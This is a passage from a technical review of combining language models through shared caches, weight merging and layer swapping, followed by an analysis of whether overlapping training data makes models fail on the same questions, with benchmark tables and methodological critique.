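where *Sₘ* is the sharer's cache at the matching layer and *Fₙ* is a small trained network. A trained switch can also turn the addition off for a layer. The connector pairs the last layers of the two models first and works backwards. If the models split text differently, it converts each of the receiver's tokens back into characters and finds the sharer's token that covers most of them. Unlike in CALM, the sharer processes only the prompt and takes no part once the receiver starts to answer.

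The connector was trained on 500,000 general questions and instructions while both models stayed frozen. In the main experiment, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B and the sharer was Qwen2.5-0.5B, two small general models from successive generations. The table gives their average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
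| Sharer alone | 41.6% |
| Receiver fine-tuned on the same data | 41.5% |
| Sharer writes advice for the receiver | 42.6% |
| Cache-to-Cache with a second copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache with the sharer | 48.0% |

The joined system scored 11.0 points higher than the receiver alone and 5.4 points higher than when the models exchanged text. It was also faster than exchanging text, because the sharer didn't have to write anything. On one test, a question took 0.45 seconds instead of 1.6. However, 9.5 of the 11 points remained when the receiver exchanged caches with a copy of itself. A copy has no knowledge that the receiver lacks, so only about 1.5 points come from the sharer being a different model. Fu and colleagues interpret those points as complementary understanding, and suggest that a second pass through a model's own cache is useful in itself.

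Part of the gain may come from the joined system writing its answers in a recognisable form more often. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was in such a form, and a small model can know the right option and still fail to write it that way. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) tested the same Qwen3-0.6B on three of the four tests, but compared the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. Scored this way, the model alone averaged 49.8 per cent, almost the same as the 50.0 per cent that the joined system reached on those three tests under the stricter scoring. The two experiments may differ in other ways, including the prompts, so this is only a hint. A gain from better-formed answers would explain why a copy of the receiver helped nearly as much as another model.

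Fu and colleagues also tried specialists as sharers, this time training the connector on 15,000 questions from the same family as the test, MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge in many subjects. The pair scored 46.9 per cent when the sharer was Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model that scored 25.1 per cent alone, no better than guessing among four options. The pair scored 46.5 with the general model of the same size as the sharer, and 46.1 with a larger maths model. The sharer's speciality made almost no difference. A general-knowledge test gives a code model little chance to contribute, so these results neither support nor rule out a benefit on programming tasks.

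A more elaborate connector allowed a closer look at the maths model. The joined system answered some questions that neither model could answer alone, but it got right only 51 per cent of the questions that the maths model had answered correctly by itself.

Khare dropped the trained connector altogether. His method, CacheFuse, takes a weighted average of two models' caches:

*C* = *θS* + (1 − *θ*)*R*

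where *S* is the sharer's cache, *R* the receiver's, and *θ* the sharer's share. This requires caches of identical shape, which Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B happen to have. With the larger model as sharer, the 4-billion-parameter receiver beat both models on all four tests, by 0.5 to 1.6 points over the stronger one. These figures use the best value of *θ* for each test, so they are slightly flattering.

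The method's success is surprising because the numbers in two separately trained models should not line up. When Khare replaced the smaller model's entire cache with the larger one's, the smaller model still correctly answered 83.5 per cent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test. The figure was 39.2 per cent in the opposite direction, and two even smaller Qwen3 models did no better than guessing in either direction. The way Alibaba made the 8B and 4B models probably gave them similar internal arrangements, and CacheFuse is unlikely to work for models without such a connection.

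Exchanging text sometimes worked better than CacheFuse. When the smaller model wrote a one-sentence hint for the larger model, the larger model did better on all four tests than it did with the blended cache. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 46.9 per cent with the hint, 44.8 with the cache and 44.4 alone.

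## Can skills be combined by merging weights?

CALM, UltraFuser and Cache-to-Cache all run two or more models to answer one question. Weight merging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of its components, and most merging methods need no further training. But the two specialists' skills must then share the same weights and can interfere with each other.

### Adding what each specialist learned

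Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before:

*τ* = *θ*(fine-tuned) − *θ*(base)

To combine two specialists that share a base model, they add both vectors to it:

*θ*(merged) = *θ*(base) + *λ*(*τ*₁ + *τ*₂)

The number *λ* sets how far the merged model moves from the base model, and is chosen by testing several values on held-out data.

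Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model. Fine-tuning on code raises it to 0.58, and fine-tuning on mathematics raises it to 0.56. With *λ* = 1, the changes of +0.08 and +0.06 add up to give a merged weight of 0.64. If both specialists needed the same adjustment, adding the two overshoots it. Another weight starts at −0.20. Code training moves it to −0.13 and mathematics training moves it to −0.27, so the changes cancel and the merged weight stays at its base value of −0.20. Setting *λ* = 0.5 gives the plain average of the two specialists, which avoids the overshoot but halves any change that only one of them made.

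Two common refinements are meant to reduce the conflicts. TIES-Merging keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, and where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, it drops the changes in the direction with the smaller total. DARE sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops nine in ten, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten.

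Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are usually close to perpendicular, but the angle alone doesn't show that a merge is safe. Task vectors are perpendicular if the specialists changed different weights, which is harmless. The two vectors in the example, (0.08, 0.07) and (0.06, −0.07), are also almost perpendicular, even though they conflict on the second weight, because their agreement on the first weight offsets that conflict when the angle is calculated.

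Merging worked well for image classifiers. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight tasks, such as recognising car models and traffic signs. When they added two task vectors, the merged model kept 98.9 per cent of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 per cent. The merged models handled more tasks than any single specialist, but each task was one that a specialist could already do.

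Another of their experiments came closer to combining skills. They wanted a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive, without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took a task vector for judging Amazon reviews, added one for predicting Yelp text and subtracted one for predicting Amazon text. A medium-sized T5 language model built this way scored 93.0 per cent, compared with 92.3 for the Amazon specialist and 93.4 for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. There was little room for improvement, because the Amazon specialist was already within 1.1 points of the model trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

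Researchers only partly understand why this arithmetic works. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute it to weight disentanglement, roughly meaning that each task vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task and hardly affects the others. That would explain how one model can have two skills, but not how it can use both on the same problem. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a possible explanation, arguing that adding two task vectors approximately adds the two specialists' internal states. If so, the later layers receive something from each. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still described the reasons for merging's success as poorly understood.

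### Why do the models need a common ancestor?

A task vector only makes sense relative to a base model, and two models with different bases may store the same skill in different places. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Network A computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

which always equals *x*. Its two units have incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Network B contains the same units in the opposite order, so its incoming weights are −1 and 1, and so are its outgoing weights. It computes exactly the same function. But the average of the two networks has only zeros as weights, and it outputs 0 whatever *x* is.

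Aligning the neurons before averaging fixes this case. Swapping B's two units makes its weights match A's, so their average is a working network. A real layer has thousands of units, so an algorithm has to work out which unit in one network corresponds to which in the other. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, list several methods for this and say that merging models from different base models requires alignment.

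Reordering cannot align a feature that only one model has learned. If A has a unit that responds to a pattern in protein sequences and B has learned nothing similar, the algorithm will pair A's unit with an unrelated one, and averaging will weaken both. Yet the features that only one model has are the reason for joining specialists. Reordering also cannot match units one-to-one between networks whose layers differ in number or width.

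Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly avoid these problems, and there is often a path between their weights along which the model keeps working well. But the need for a shared base model limits which specialists can be merged. For example, a code specialist built on Llama and a mathematics specialist built on Mistral, another family of open models, are unsuitable for simple addition. Developers who merge versions of a model during their own training don't face this restriction, because all the versions come from the same model.

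### Japanese mathematics

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI made one of the best-known attempts to combine skills by merging. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), they merged a Japanese language model, Shisa Gamma, with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three have 7 billion parameters and descend from Mistral-7B. The researchers used a test of 250 school mathematics problems in Japanese and counted an answer only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

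They combined TIES-Merging and DARE, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find good settings. The algorithm tried a batch of settings, then kept varying the ones that scored well, for 1,000 trials in total. Each parent had two settings, its weight in the sum and the share of its changes to keep, so the algorithm had six numbers to choose. It scored every trial on 1,069 other problems translated into Japanese.

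| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4% |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merged with DARE and TIES, without the search | 35.2% |
| Merged with the search | 52.0% |
| Merged with the search, then combined with layers from Shisa Gamma | 55.2% |

A chart of the individual answers shows that the merged models solved problems that none of the three parents solved. The total scores alone could not show this, because the parents' scores add up to 58.0 per cent and a perfect router could have done as well. In a second experiment, two parents of 13 billion parameters scored 13.2 and 8.0 per cent, and the merged model scored 31.2. Even if the parents had no correct answers in common, they could have solved only 21.2 per cent between them, so the merged model solved at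 least 25 problems that neither parent did.

The score of 52.0 per cent mixes joint capability with a simpler improvement, answering in the right language. WizardMath can clearly do the mathematics, since it solves 83.2 per cent of such problems in English, but some of the mathematics models' failures in Japanese were less serious than they look. When Akiba and colleagues examined a merged 13B model's successes, they found that in some cases the mathematics parent had reasoned correctly but lost the mark for answering in English. In others, it had misunderstood the Japanese or reasoned badly. Combining knowledge of Japanese with mathematical skill would help with the misunderstandings, while the answers in English needed only a change of output language.

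The fine-tuned model's 43.2 per cent is a useful comparison because fine-tuning should have corrected the language of the answers fairly easily. The merged model still solved 22 more of the 250 problems. Merging also raised the average score on a set of general Japanese tests to 70.5, above all three parents, while fine-tuning lowered WizardMath's score from 60.1 to 55.9. The two methods used the same data but not the same amount of computation, because the search had candidate models answer more than a million questions. The search also rewarded correct answers directly. A closer comparison would have trained WizardMath by reinforcement learning, with the same reward for a correct answer in Japanese.

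As with LangBridge, translating the questions into English would be a strong alternative. Akiba and colleagues reply that some questions also require knowledge of Japanese culture, which an English mathematics model may lack. They show merged models answering a few such questions, but these are selected examples.

The last row of the table uses a different technique, layer stacking, which resembles stitching without a trained map. The search chose a path through the layers of two models and a scaling factor for the internal states at each jump. In the 13B experiment, leaving out the scaling lowered the score from 34.0 to 26.4 per cent. Layer stacking doesn't formally require a common ancestor, but Akiba and colleagues warn that simple scaling fails if one parent has been fine-tuned for much longer. They suspect that the longer fine-tuning changes the order of the numbers in that model's internal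 states.

### Outer layers from one model, middle layers from another

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, avoided most of the interference by replacing some of one specialist's layers with another's rather than adding their weights together. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. Mathematics training mainly changed the second half of the network, while language training changed the first and last few layers most. When they restored the first five and last two of a mathematics specialist's 32 layers to their original weights, it did no worse at mathematics, so they could replace those layers with the language specialist's.

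This fits other evidence that models trained largely on English convert text from other languages into something close to English in their early layers, reason in the middle layers, and convert back in the final ones. Bandarkar and colleagues also averaged the two specialists' weights in the layers next to each boundary, but this made no statistically significant difference, probably because the two sets of weights were still similar.

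| Mathematics problems solved, average | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 33.6% |
| Language specialist | 24.7% | 20.0% | 33.5% | 35.9% |
| Mathematics specialist | 29.5% | 20.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| Averaged weights, best setting | 29.3% | 20.9% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| Swapped layers, default setting | 32.4% | 22.7% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

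Swapping raised scores by about three points over the mathematics specialist in Swahili and Telugu, where the base model was weakest, but lowered them by four points in Japanese. Both specialists could already solve some problems in every language, so the gains are higher accuracy on the same task.

The Japanese result seems surprising given Akiba and colleagues' large improvement. One possible reason is that Bandarkar and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, which show a model what sort of answer to give, while Akiba and colleagues gave none and rejected reasoning in English. So the failures of Akiba and colleagues' parent models may have been easier to correct.

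For Swahili, Bandarkar and colleagues also trained a single model on the Swahili and mathematics data together. It averaged 32.1 per cent, almost the same as swapping, and 46.0 per cent across all the languages in the test, compared with 44.1 for swapping. They stress that their best swapped model reached 36.4 per cent with the default setting, while the best jointly trained one reached only 32.8. But they had nine swapped models and only three jointly trained ones, so swapping had more chances to produce a high score. The averages suggest that layer swapping roughly matches joint training on the target language. Swapping is useful mainly to someone who already has the two specialists.

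### A coding model that can use pictures

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisCodex*, merged components that are less alike. One parent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts pictures and text, and the other was a coding model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, which accepts only text. The language part of both descends from Qwen2.5. They left the image encoder and its connector alone and merged only the language part:

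*θ*(merged) = *θ*(base) + 0.7*τ*(vision) + 0.3*τ*(code)

Because 0.7 and 0.3 add to one, the base model's weights cancel out, and the result is a weighted average of the two parent models. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the merged model on 598,000 coding examples, most of them with pictures. Finding out what merging contributed therefore requires comparing this model with others that had the same fine-tuning.

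| System | MMCode | ChartMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language parent | 5.3 | 38.3 |
| Coding parent (cannot take in pictures) | – | – |
| *After fine-tuning on the coding examples:* | | |
| Vision-language parent alone | 6.8 | 70.6 |
| Merged with a general language model | 6.8 | 72.5 |
| Language part replaced by the coding parent | 11.0 | 70.9 |
| Merged with the coding parent | 11.0 | 74.1 |

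The MMCode score is the percentage of illustrated programming problems that a system solves on its first attempt. In ChartMimic, the system writes code to reproduce a chart, and the scores are GPT-4o's ratings of the results.

Fine-tuning produced nearly all the improvement on charts, and merging added 3.5 points. On the programming problems, merging produced most of the gain. That gain evidently depended on the coding parent's training, because merging with a general model brought no improvement. Merging with two other coding models gave smaller improvements, to 8.0 and 8.4 per cent. Jiang and colleagues chose the 0.7 from four candidates by their scores on MMCode itself, so the 11.0 is slightly inflated. With larger parents and no such tuning, merging raised the score only from 14.4 to 15.6.

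Replacing the language part with the coding model scored 11.0 per cent on MMCode, the same as merging. Both methods therefore brought in the programming skill, but merging better preserved the link between language and pictures, which matters more for charts. It would also be useful to know how many MMCode problems the coding model can solve from the text alone. If it solved about as many as the merged model, the merged model's success would depend little on vision.

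Akiba and colleagues had earlier merged Shisa Gamma into the language part of LLaVA, another vision-language model. On questions about photographs from Japan, LLaVA's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 41.1 to 51.2 after the merge. As in their mathematics test, replies in the wrong language scored zero.

### What happens when nobody selects the partners?

In all these experiments, researchers chose parents with complementary skills, and they often searched for good settings too. Hitit and colleagues tested merging without either step. For each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, they collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions and merged random groups of 2 to 12. They compared six merging methods on 16 standard benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and science questions.

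Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, reliably gave a noticeable improvement. Its merges of two models beat the base model in 49 per cent of cases, with an average change of −0.02 points. Merges of four models beat it in 88 per cent of cases, and merges of six or more always did. Merging all 12 gained 1.02 points on average. TIES-Merging gained 0.13 points with all 12, and two methods that reshape the task vectors more aggressively lost 2.4 and 5.4 points. The methods that did worst also moved the weights furthest from the base model.

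Merging helped, which is a little surprising because only a quarter of the fine-tuned models were better than their own base model. Some useful changes evidently reinforced each other while the harmful ones partly cancelled. Hitit and colleagues also say that task arithmetic usually beat the best individual fine-tuned model, but their figures for this are hard to trust. They report that 75 per cent of the individual versions of the smaller Qwen model scored higher than the best one, which is impossible. With Llama 3.1 8B, no merged version matched the best individual one.

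These results don't contradict the Japanese mathematics experiment. An average over 16 benchmarks, none of which requires two specialists' skills at once, would largely hide such an improvement. Hitit and colleagues also fixed their settings in advance, and settings can make a large difference. When Akiba and colleagues' three parent models were merged using TIES-Merging with standard settings, the result solved 4.4 per cent of the problems, fewer than any of the parents. After Akiba and colleagues searched for better settings, a method from the same family solved 52.0 per cent. Someone who merges two randomly chosen models should expect about an even chance of improving on the base model, and a large gain seems to require both well-chosen parents and examples of the target task.

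### Specialists that have grown too far apart

More specialised parent models have more to contribute, but they may also be harder to merge. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, looked for the point where this becomes a problem. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, one on mathematics word problems and the other on code. At intervals during training, they merged the two copies and measured how well the merged model predicted text that requires both skills, such as a program that solves a word problem.

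Each specialist kept improving on its own subject, but the merged model improved at first and then got steadily worse. Over the same period, the specialists' internal states became less similar, both on the joint task and on ordinary web text. Pari and colleagues say the specialists lacked compatible specialisation, which means having different knowledge but a shared way to communicate it.

A simpler explanation would be that each specialist was forgetting general skills that the joint task also needs. Pari and colleagues tried mixing some of the original training text back in, a common way to limit forgetting, but the merged model did not improve, which counts somewhat against forgetting as the whole explanation. Testing each specialist alone on the joint task over time would show more directly whether the merging or the specialists had got worse.

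Pari and colleagues' merged model kept one type of block from both specialists in every layer and either averaged the outputs or let a trained router set the proportions for each token. This does not strictly merge weights, but they preferred it because it worked better than averaging the weights. More flexible routers lowered the error further, but the improvement levelled off when the routers could also combine blocks from different depths. The researchers report that averaging internal states was also less effective than fine-tuning the base model directly on the target task. They conclude that models should exchange information through something more like language.

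An experiment with GPT-2 that measures only prediction error cannot establish where the turning point lies for current models. Shisa Gamma, for example, merged well with the mathematics models even though it was fine-tuned from a model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese, far more than in an ordinary fine-tuning run. But the search also kept an unusually large share of Shisa Gamma's weight changes, so a model that has changed that much may need special treatment. The amount of training alone is probably a poor guide to whether two specialists remain compatible.

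### Merged models that solved what others missed

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a system that evolves populations of models instead of making a single merge. It starts with general, mathematics and code versions of one base model, then repeatedly merges pairs of models by their task vectors and adds a little noise to the weights. A larger language model writes new tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how many models succeed. AC/DC keeps the models that do well, along with weaker ones that solve different tasks from the stronger models. It finally selects the three or eight models that together solve the most generated tasks.

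Dai and colleagues then tested the selected group on ordinary benchmarks. They mainly report the group's coverage, but they also tested whether a system could pick the right answer from those the members gave. The table shows the merged models' lead in percentage points.

| Base model | Coverage: three merged models against the three original specialists | Coverage: eight merged models against eight attempts by the general model | One chosen answer: three merged models against the three specialists |
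|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +2.1 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.4 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.2 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | +9.7 | +7.0 | +11.7 |

The DeepSeek models improved greatly on every comparison. For the three Qwen families, asking the general model the same question eight times gave nearly the same coverage as using eight merged models. When the system had to choose one answer, the three merged models did worse than the three specialists they came from.

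Coverage also rises when guesses are more varied. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight independent random guesses include the right answer 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). Eight attempts by one model are likely to repeat the same mistake, so a more varied group can have higher coverage even if its models are no better at answering the questions. This makes comparisons with a single attempt by a larger model especially misleading. On average, eight merged models had 10.2 points more coverage than one much larger model, but were 0.3 points behind it when they had to give a single answer.

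Dai and colleagues show three benchmark questions that at least one merged model answered correctly and all the baselines missed. The baselines made 11 attempts at each question: one each by the mathematics and code specialists, eight by the general model, and one by a model with 72 billion parameters. The merged models therefore did not succeed merely by having more tries. But among thousands of questions, some will show this pattern by chance, and on others a baseline will have succeeded where the merged models failed.

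Answer length is a more ordinary explanation for one of the three, a physics question. The test marked most answers longer than 1,024 tokens as wrong, and most of the baselines' answers exceeded that limit. The process that produced the merged models allowed only 512 tokens, so it favoured concise answers. For a school arithmetic problem, Dai and colleagues suggest that merging with the general model made an overly narrow mathematics specialist more flexible. That would be a real benefit, but a single example can't establish it.

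To show that merging combined the specialists' skills, Dai and colleagues would need questions that demonstrably require knowledge from more than one of them, such as both code and mathematics. The same merged model would have to answer these questions repeatedly, and every model would need enough room to finish its answers. At least for the Qwen models, the published results are better explained by several varied attempts covering more questions than one attempt would. Dai and colleagues say that AC/DC finds new skills mainly by recombining its starting models, and that those models' abilities limit what it can reach. The method also needs starting models with the same base, and it works poorly when heavy fine-tuning has moved their weights far apart.

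## How much of the gain does overlapping training data remove?

The 2023 thread's overlap argument against joining language models is that developers train them on much the same text, so the models learn much the same facts and skills, fail on the same tasks, and add little to each other. Each step needs its own evidence, because two models may learn different things from the same text, and two models with different knowledge may still both fail on the hardest questions.

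### What do shared failures cost?

Suppose two models each solve 70 per cent of tasks. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of tasks, and the pair's coverage is 91 per cent. If both fail on 24 per cent, coverage is only 76 per cent. For two models that each fail with probability *q* and fail together with probability *b*, the correlation of their errors is

*r* = (*b* − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

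In the second case this is 0.15/0.21, or about 0.71. Rearranging the formula gives the coverage that the second model adds:

gain = *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

With *q* = 0.3, the second model adds 21 points if the errors are independent, 6 points if they correlate at 0.71, and nothing if the models always fail together. Accurate models have less to gain. If both are right 95 per cent of the time, the second adds less than 5 points even if their errors are independent.

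Averaging follows a different rule, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995 for numerical predictions. The squared error of the average prediction equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement. Disagreement is the average squared distance between each prediction and the average prediction. If the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1. Each prediction is 3 away from 11, so their disagreement is 9, which is the difference between 10 and 1.

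Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use a version of this rule for next-token probabilities. They average the logarithms of the models' probabilities and rescale the results to add up to one. Then

loss of the joined system = average loss of the models − spread

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, and the spread measures how far the models' probabilities lie from the pooled ones. In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, A's probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B's were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Pooling them in this way raises the correct second token from 0.40 to 0.47. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.75, and the difference of 0.17 is the spread.

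Disagreement between models is useful only if their average loss stays low. A model that guesses at random disagrees with every good model, but including it usually raises the average loss by more than the added disagreement offsets.

Correlated errors also reduce the gain from merging weights. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) treats each specialist's weights as ideal values plus random error from a limited training set. In this simplified theory, some mixture of two specialists beats one of them alone unless their errors are perfectly correlated or vanish, and training them on separate data keeps the correlation small. Averaging two equally noisy estimates whose errors have correlation *r* leaves (1 + *r*)/2 of the original variance, which is half if the errors are independent and 86 per cent if *r* is 0.71.

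### How alike is the text that models learn from?

A code model and a general model have usually been trained on much of the same data. The Pile, a public dataset used to train general models, contains code from GitHub and programming questions from Stack Exchange alongside Wikipedia, old books and medical abstracts. Code specialists such as CodeLlama often start as general models, so they are trained on general text before they are trained on code.

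Shared vocabulary is a poor measure of how much two training sets overlap, because texts with different content can use mostly the same words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that samples of two large web collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, each contained 99.99 per cent of the vocabulary in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Yet models of the same size trained on the two samples scored 73.7 and 70.2 per cent on those questions.

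It is possible to compare models without access to their training data. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, took 10,000 passages from the Pile, each about 1,000 bytes long, and recorded the logarithm of the probability that each of 1,018 models gave to each passage. They then subtracted each model's average and each passage's average. The remaining list of 10,000 numbers, *q*, records which passages a model predicts unusually well or badly. The distance between two models' lists approximates the difference between the text they would generate:

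KL(*i*, *j*) ≈ ‖*qᵢ* − *qⱼ*‖² / (2 × 10,000)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra length needed to encode model *i*'s text with model *j*'s probabilities.

Code models formed a compact group on the resulting map, in a region where models do relatively well on text from GitHub and Stack Exchange. The ten nearest neighbours of Google's CodeGemma 2B were all code models from other developers. Gemma 2B, the general model Google developed it from, was not among them. At least in this case, training on code changed the model's predictions so much that its subject affected its position on the map more than its ancestry did. This weakens the overlap argument as it applies to the pairing the thread discussed, because a code model and a general model can differ a great deal even if one descends from the other.

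The map is less reliable for judging the size of such differences. Oyama and colleagues warn that their approximation gets worse when a model fits the test passages poorly. Those passages are mostly ordinary prose, which code models probably fit less well than general models do.

Models that predict the same kinds of text well tend to have similar abilities. A simple statistical model used only the lists to predict average scores on six benchmarks. For types of model it had not been fitted to, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.95. But two models with the same average score may fail on different questions.

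### Do language models fail on the same questions?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

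These figures do not measure how much coverage a second model adds, because they exclude the questions that only one model gets wrong. In the earlier example, two models with independent failures could choose the same wrong answer every time they both failed, and their coverage would still be 91 per cent. Shared wrong answers do more damage when a system votes or averages, because the second model then reinforces the first one's mistake.

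Models may also make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared training text. Models trained on different material can still choose the same wrong option because it seems plausible. Errors in the answer key would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same questions, and would account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes as models improved. Either could help explain why more accurate models agree more.

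Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that also counts the questions only one model gets wrong:

*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a task if both are right or both are wrong. In the example with 76 per cent coverage, they agree on 88 per cent of tasks, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 58 per cent. So *k* = (0.88 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.71, the same as the correlation. Goel and colleagues' version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

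Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary look at Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to make the mistakes diverse again. They did not establish what caused the trend.

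In another experiment, they paired small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with larger ones of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks, and fine-tuned both on correct answers. The small models averaged 79.2 per cent accuracy and the larger ones 86.3. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one of the pair got right, was 89.2 per cent. With the same average accuracies and independent errors, it would have been about 97 per cent. The small model therefore added about 3 points to what the larger one achieved alone, instead of nearly 11.

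Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the small models' answers. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models had been less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. When the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Complementary knowledge seems to matter, but much of the raw correlation came from the accuracy difference.

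Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models have no knowledge in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests shared training data as one of several possible explanations. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters ignored the questions and independently chose numbers around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would correlate at 0.86 if half the events happened.

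*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that estimated rough quantities. With *N* models and a correlation of *r*, the number of independent estimates they are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

so 30 models were worth only about 1.65. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. If shared training text were the main cause, one would expect a stronger family resemblance, since models from one family probably have more of their training data in common.

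### Does shared text cause the shared failures?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, closely controlled how much the training data overlapped, though with small models that made predictions from tables of personal data. They compared groups of two or three models trained on records of the same people with groups in which each model trained on different people from the same population. Each model in a group predicted something different about a person, such as whether they had a job or whether they had health insurance. Bommasani and colleagues then divided the rate at which all the models failed on the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the example with 76 per cent coverage, this ratio would be 0.24/0.09, or about 2.7.

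Models trained on data from the same people generally shared more failures than models trained on data from different people, although individual error rates were almost identical in both groups. This supports the overlap argument, but in some cases separate data produced as many shared failures or more. The difference also shrank as the samples grew, because large samples from one population contain much the same information.

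Surprisingly, Bommasani and colleagues found that, among larger image models, classifiers trained from scratch on a collection of celebrity photographs shared more failures than classifiers that all started from CLIP. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. Sharing a large, varied dataset may therefore do less harm than sharing a small, peculiar one.

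In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), researchers trained one general language model halfway, made eight copies and continued training each on different text. In one version, each copy trained on a different one of eight sources, while in the other, the researchers pooled the same text and divided it randomly among the copies. They joined the copies by blending their next-token probabilities, giving more weight to copies that suited the text. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

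| System | The eight training sources | Eight other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Eight models, text divided at random | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Eight models, text divided by source | 13.0 | 16.3 |

All three systems used the same training compute, but each group of eight had 10.4 billion parameters in total. The random group did worse than the single model despite its extra parameters. Each of its members had received less training than the single model, and their predictions probably differed too little to make up for that.

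The eight copies trained on separate portions of the text in both versions, so the amount of shared text does not explain the difference. Portions drawn at random from one pool teach similar things even if no document appears in two of them, while portions from different sources do not. The gain from joining depends on how similar the portions' contents are, which a count of shared documents does not measure.

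Part of the benefit also came from choosing the right specialist. On the eight training sources, using only the specialist that seemed to suit the text best gave a perplexity of 13.8, better than the single model's 14.2. Blending specialists lowered it to 13.0.

Combining image classifiers also helped more when they were trained on different data. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models, most of them within a narrow range of accuracy. Models that differed only in their random starting weights made the most similar errors, followed by those with different architectures and then those with different training data. A standard ImageNet classifier scored 76.5 per cent and ALIGN, trained on a different collection, scored 75.5, but together they reached 83.4. The models with the least similar errors usually differed in their training objective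 as well, so the data may not be the only cause.

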